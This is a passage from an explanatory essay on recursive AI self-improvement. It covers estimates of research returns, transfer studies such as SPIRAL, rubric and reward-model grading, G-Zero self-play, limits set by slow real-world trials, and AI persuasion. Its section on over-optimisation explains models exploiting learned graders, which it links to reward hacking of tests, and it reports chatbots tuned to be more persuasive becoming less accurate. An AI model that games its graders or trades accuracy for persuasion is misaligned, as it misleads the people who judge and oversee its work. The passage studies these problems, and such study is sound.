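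Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates roughly 0.8 for Stockfish. Estimating r is difficult because researchers' efforts and the computing power they use tend to grow together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress.

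### Computing power as a brake

The formula assumes that research goes twice as fast when AI becomes twice as efficient. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company has a limited number of them. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the labour without adding computing power makes research only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this is about 1.26, so progress slows down, whereas under the original assumption it would accelerate. With computing power fixed, progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

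One reply is that more efficient methods also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but less if each generation of models requires larger experiments. Companies can also buy more chips, and have been doing so on an enormous scale. This speeds up progress, but the extra speed comes from investors' money and chip factories rather than from AI systems helping to build their successors.

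Economists have begun to model these effects together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published in METR's *Notes* in July, describes a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic does not settle that question, because the figure of 1.9 compares the speed of progress in two periods, and r cannot be determined from it. Progress could stay at twice the old rate even with r below 1, as long as Anthropic keeps adding computing power. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the rate would have to keep rising without that added power.

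There are some hints that AI progress might keep accelerating. METR saw evidence that certain growth rates had recently increased further, and it found no shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, METR is not confident in this conclusion, having changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of these limits may be. One year of scores from a handful of models is also hardly enough to distinguish a one-time increase in speed from the start of a continuing acceleration.

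Forecasters have still reacted strongly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Rodriguez, he now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that even the people who worry most about AI risks usually think the most extreme ones are more likely a few years away than a few months. Cotra agrees with the sceptics that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

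## Work that has no automatic score

For most intellectual work, no program can judge the result, such as whether medical advice is sound, a policy paper is useful or a short story is good. The argument from chess can apply to such work in two ways. Models could practise on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and their skill could spread to other work, an effect researchers call *transfer*. Or something other than a checking program, usually another language model, could grade the work.

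### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks. Language models played against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Each model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

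In many games one side has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each game and each side, and trains on

A = R − b

where R is the result. If the first player has averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 percent.

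The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
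| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models cannot have learned any algebra from tic-tac-toe, so they must have learned to make better use of what they already knew. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for habits of reasoning in the games and in the models' solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models went through the possible cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions, perhaps because fewer problems require it.

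The gains were small for the last two models, which had already received more training than the base models. The 4B base model had a lot of room to improve. Before training, it won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5 percent won by a program that moved at random. Self-play may mainly have taught it to think before answering, which a model needs to learn only once. The gains shrank as training continued.

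### How far training on mathematics carries over

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 published models that did well in mathematics. Many had not improved at other tasks, or had become worse at them. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

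To check that the training method was responsible, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. The table shows the average score on four tests of each kind. The third kind includes tests of following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
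| Imitation of a stronger model | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Much of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. On the remaining three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2. Huan and colleagues also compared the models' word choices and found that reinforcement learning mostly changed the use of words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. This again suggests that reinforcement learning changed how the model reasons and added little new knowledge.

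In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on the skill. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one field at a time and tested it on all four fields. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
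|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice in any field improved the model's mathematics, but it became good at logic problems and puzzles only by practicing each one directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had read a great deal of mathematics before this training but very few such puzzles, so practice in other fields could bring out its skill in mathematics but not in puzzles.

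Some of the gains are probably not gains in reasoning. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. The untrained model scored about 10 percent, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 percent, still worse than guessing. Training in a second field could also lower a model's score in the first. A model trained on science and then on mathematics fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent in science.

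*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model with 7 billion weights was trained only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 16 to 36 percent. This gain is harder to explain as more reliable use of skills the model already had, though the worked solutions it imitated may have contributed.

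### From checked answers to conversation

None of these studies shows whether practice on checkable problems makes a model better at open-ended work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with the kind of requests people send to a chatbot. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method and settings but different prompts and rewards. For the chat prompts, a model trained on people's preferences provided the reward.

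The table shows the results on a mathematics test, a programming test and two chat tests. In the chat tests, another language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
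| Questions from many subjects, with checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics helped with chat, though part of that gain may come from the base model learning to answer requests at all. Adding more checked questions didn't help further. A model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training with the reward model produced much larger gains, which grew with the share of chat prompts.

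Surprisingly, training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Better formatting explains little of this, because the base model lost only 1.8 percent of MATH500 problems to badly formatted answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent after training. But a thousand chat prompts raised the score from 71.6 to 76.4, and so few can hardly teach a model much mathematics. The model probably had most of the skill already, and many kinds of training could bring it out.

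If so, the transfer in these experiments is real but limited by what the model learned from human text. The models had at most 14 billion weights and trained for hours or days, so training on checkable problems for much longer might still build skills that transfer more widely.

### Grading by reward model and by rubric

A reward model learns from pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

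probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

matches the recorded choices as well as possible. This is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of 1 point means that people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The formula treats answers as players and each person's choice as the result of a game, although people disagree about answers and nobody disagrees about checkmate.

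A single score does not show what the grader liked. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, each with a number of points. A language model decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is

points for the criteria met / total points available

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, 5 for naming other warning signs and 5 for plain language. An answer that advises the call and uses plain language, but names no other warning signs, earns 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. Reinforcement learning can use this number as it uses the result of a test suite. The rubric also makes grading easier, because it is simpler to check whether an answer mentions an emergency call than to judge how good the answer is overall.

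In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical questions. A strong language model wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer, and a model with 7 billion weights trained on the resulting scores. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30 percent higher than a model whose grader gave one overall mark. Physicians helped write HealthBench's criteria, but a language model applies them, so training and test both reward meeting a list of points and don't measure whether patients would be better off.

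Rubrics also have the weakness that Silver and Sutton see in expert ratings, because a good idea earns no points if the rubric's writer did not think of it.

A model that judges and revises its own work is similarly biased towards what it already does. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised their drafts, the translations became more fluent and better in style, but their faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. The revisions moved the text towards the model's own way of writing.

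### G-Zero: self-play without a judge

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without a grader. Chengsong Huang had also led the work on R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, so it needs questions with short, comparable answers. G-Zero instead works on requests such as writing a resignation letter or explaining a technical idea to a beginner.

One model, the proposer, writes a request together with a hint about how to answer it well. A second model, the *generator*, answers the request without seeing the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the generator would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint:

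δ = average of [log p(word | request) − log p(word | request and hint)]

The average covers every word, or fragment of a word, in the answer, and p also depends on the words before each one. A word with a probability of 50 percent without the hint and 40 percent with it contributes log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. A high δ means the hint would have changed the answer a lot. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests, which trains it to find requests where the generator could benefit from a hint.

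The generator then answers each request with and without the hint, and training makes it more likely to give answers like the hinted one without a hint. The system discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because a hint that changes the answer drastically may have given the solution away.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the hinted answer is better. Huang and colleagues prove that the method works under idealised conditions. One condition is that wrong preferences are limited and are not concentrated in areas the training data hardly covers. The table shows the results in practice after two rounds.

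| Model | Measure | Before | R-Zero | G-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| | Average of seven scores | 34.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 24.1 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | Average of seven scores | 42.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 |

G-Zero raised the average scores by only 1 to 1.5 points, and four of the seven scores come from variants of one test of following instructions. At chat, the kind of work G-Zero is meant for, one model got slightly worse and the other got better, as judged by another language model. Qwen clearly improved at mathematics, although more than 70 percent of the training material was advice, writing and other open-ended requests. R-Zero, which trains models on mathematics, made both models worse at chat and following instructions. Two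 rounds are too few to show whether models trained with G-Zero would keep improving or later decline, as they do with R-Zero.

### When the grader's score and the quality part ways

A learned grader only approximates what people want. As a model is trained to score higher, it produces more and more answers that the grader overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality levels off and then falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. This is the same problem as reward hacking of tests, except that a learned grader cannot be fixed by adding a missing test.

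In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to write summaries that scored highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Human judges liked the summaries better after a little training. As training continued, the scores kept rising but the judges liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

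Asking people at every stage is expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. In one experiment, a language model wrote n answers and the smaller reward model chose the best. The true quality, as judged by the large model, followed the curve

R = d (α − βd)

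where d measures how far the choice moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The distance is d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n), so it grows slowly with n.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality then peaks at R = 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers R to 0.75, although the smaller reward model scores the chosen answers higher than it did at d = 2. Larger reward models and more training data moved the peak to a larger d but did not remove it.

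The simplest remedy is to stop training early or to penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Researchers have also combined several reward models and trusted only the scores on which they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that this, together with a small penalty, prevented the decline in its experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) showed that the method is limited because all the reward models can make the same mistake. Developers can also collect new human judgements of the trained model's current answers. This corrects the reward model where it matters most, but makes the process depend on people again.

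Yin and colleagues checked their chat results with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model scored lower, but the one trained on chat still scored 10.5 to 13 points higher on AlpacaEval than the ones trained on checked answers, so its advantage did not depend on the first judge. But both judges were language models, and they may share preferences that people do not have.

### When each trial takes days or years

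In some fields, work can be judged by its real-world results, such as whether an enzyme works, a product sells, or a school reform changes what pupils learn. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from these "grounded" rewards, but the results come slowly, which limits the number of trials.

AlphaZero played chess in training at a rate of about 117 million games a day. A biology laboratory in which robots fill a hundred plates a day, each with 96 small test chambers, would run 9,600 tests a day if no test took longer than a day. It would need more than 12 years to run 44 million tests, the number of games in AlphaZero's chess training. Experiments on animals or patients are far slower.

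Online businesses can run large experiments, but each gives little information. Suppose 5 percent of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new page might raise this to 5.1 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the shop needs about 1.5 million visitors to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 100,000 visitors a day, the test takes 15 days. Fishtest also needs many games to detect a small improvement to Stockfish, but it can play them faster by adding computers, while a shop has no such easy way to get more customers.

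A government may get to test a policy only once in several years, with no otherwise identical country for comparison. People also disagree about which results would count as success. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem from evaluating it, and one that a better verifier does not solve.

Language models need far fewer trials than AlphaZero because they do not start from random moves. The chat training by Yin and colleagues used about 61,000 answers, which the imaginary laboratory could match in a week. But that training probably brought out skills the model already had. Discovering something that no expert knows may take many more attempts, which would make the laboratory's speed important again.

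Simulations could replace some of the real trials. This works well where the laws are known and the calculation is manageable, as in much of engineering. Where researchers have to train the simulator on data, it becomes another learned grader, and a search for the best design will also find designs it overrates. MuZero's learned model worked well partly because data from real games kept correcting it.

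### Better persuaders than the experts

AI systems can still outperform experts at work without formal rules. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

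This is strong evidence that AI can surpass people even where no program can check the answer. It would also support the argument from chess if the systems had learned to persuade by practising on one another, but beating people at a task does not show how a system learned it. A language model is trained on a great many speeches, sales pitches and arguments written by people, and it can produce relevant facts faster than any canvasser.

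In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers recorded conversations between chatbots and people and measured how much each person's opinion changed. They used these data to train a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and chatbots then used the model to choose among a dozen or more candidate replies. The chatbots became more persuasive but less accurate. Every new trial took a person's time because the researchers had to measure the change in that person's opinion. Two chatbots arguing with each other could produce millions of debates a day, but someone would still have to find out which arguments change people's minds.
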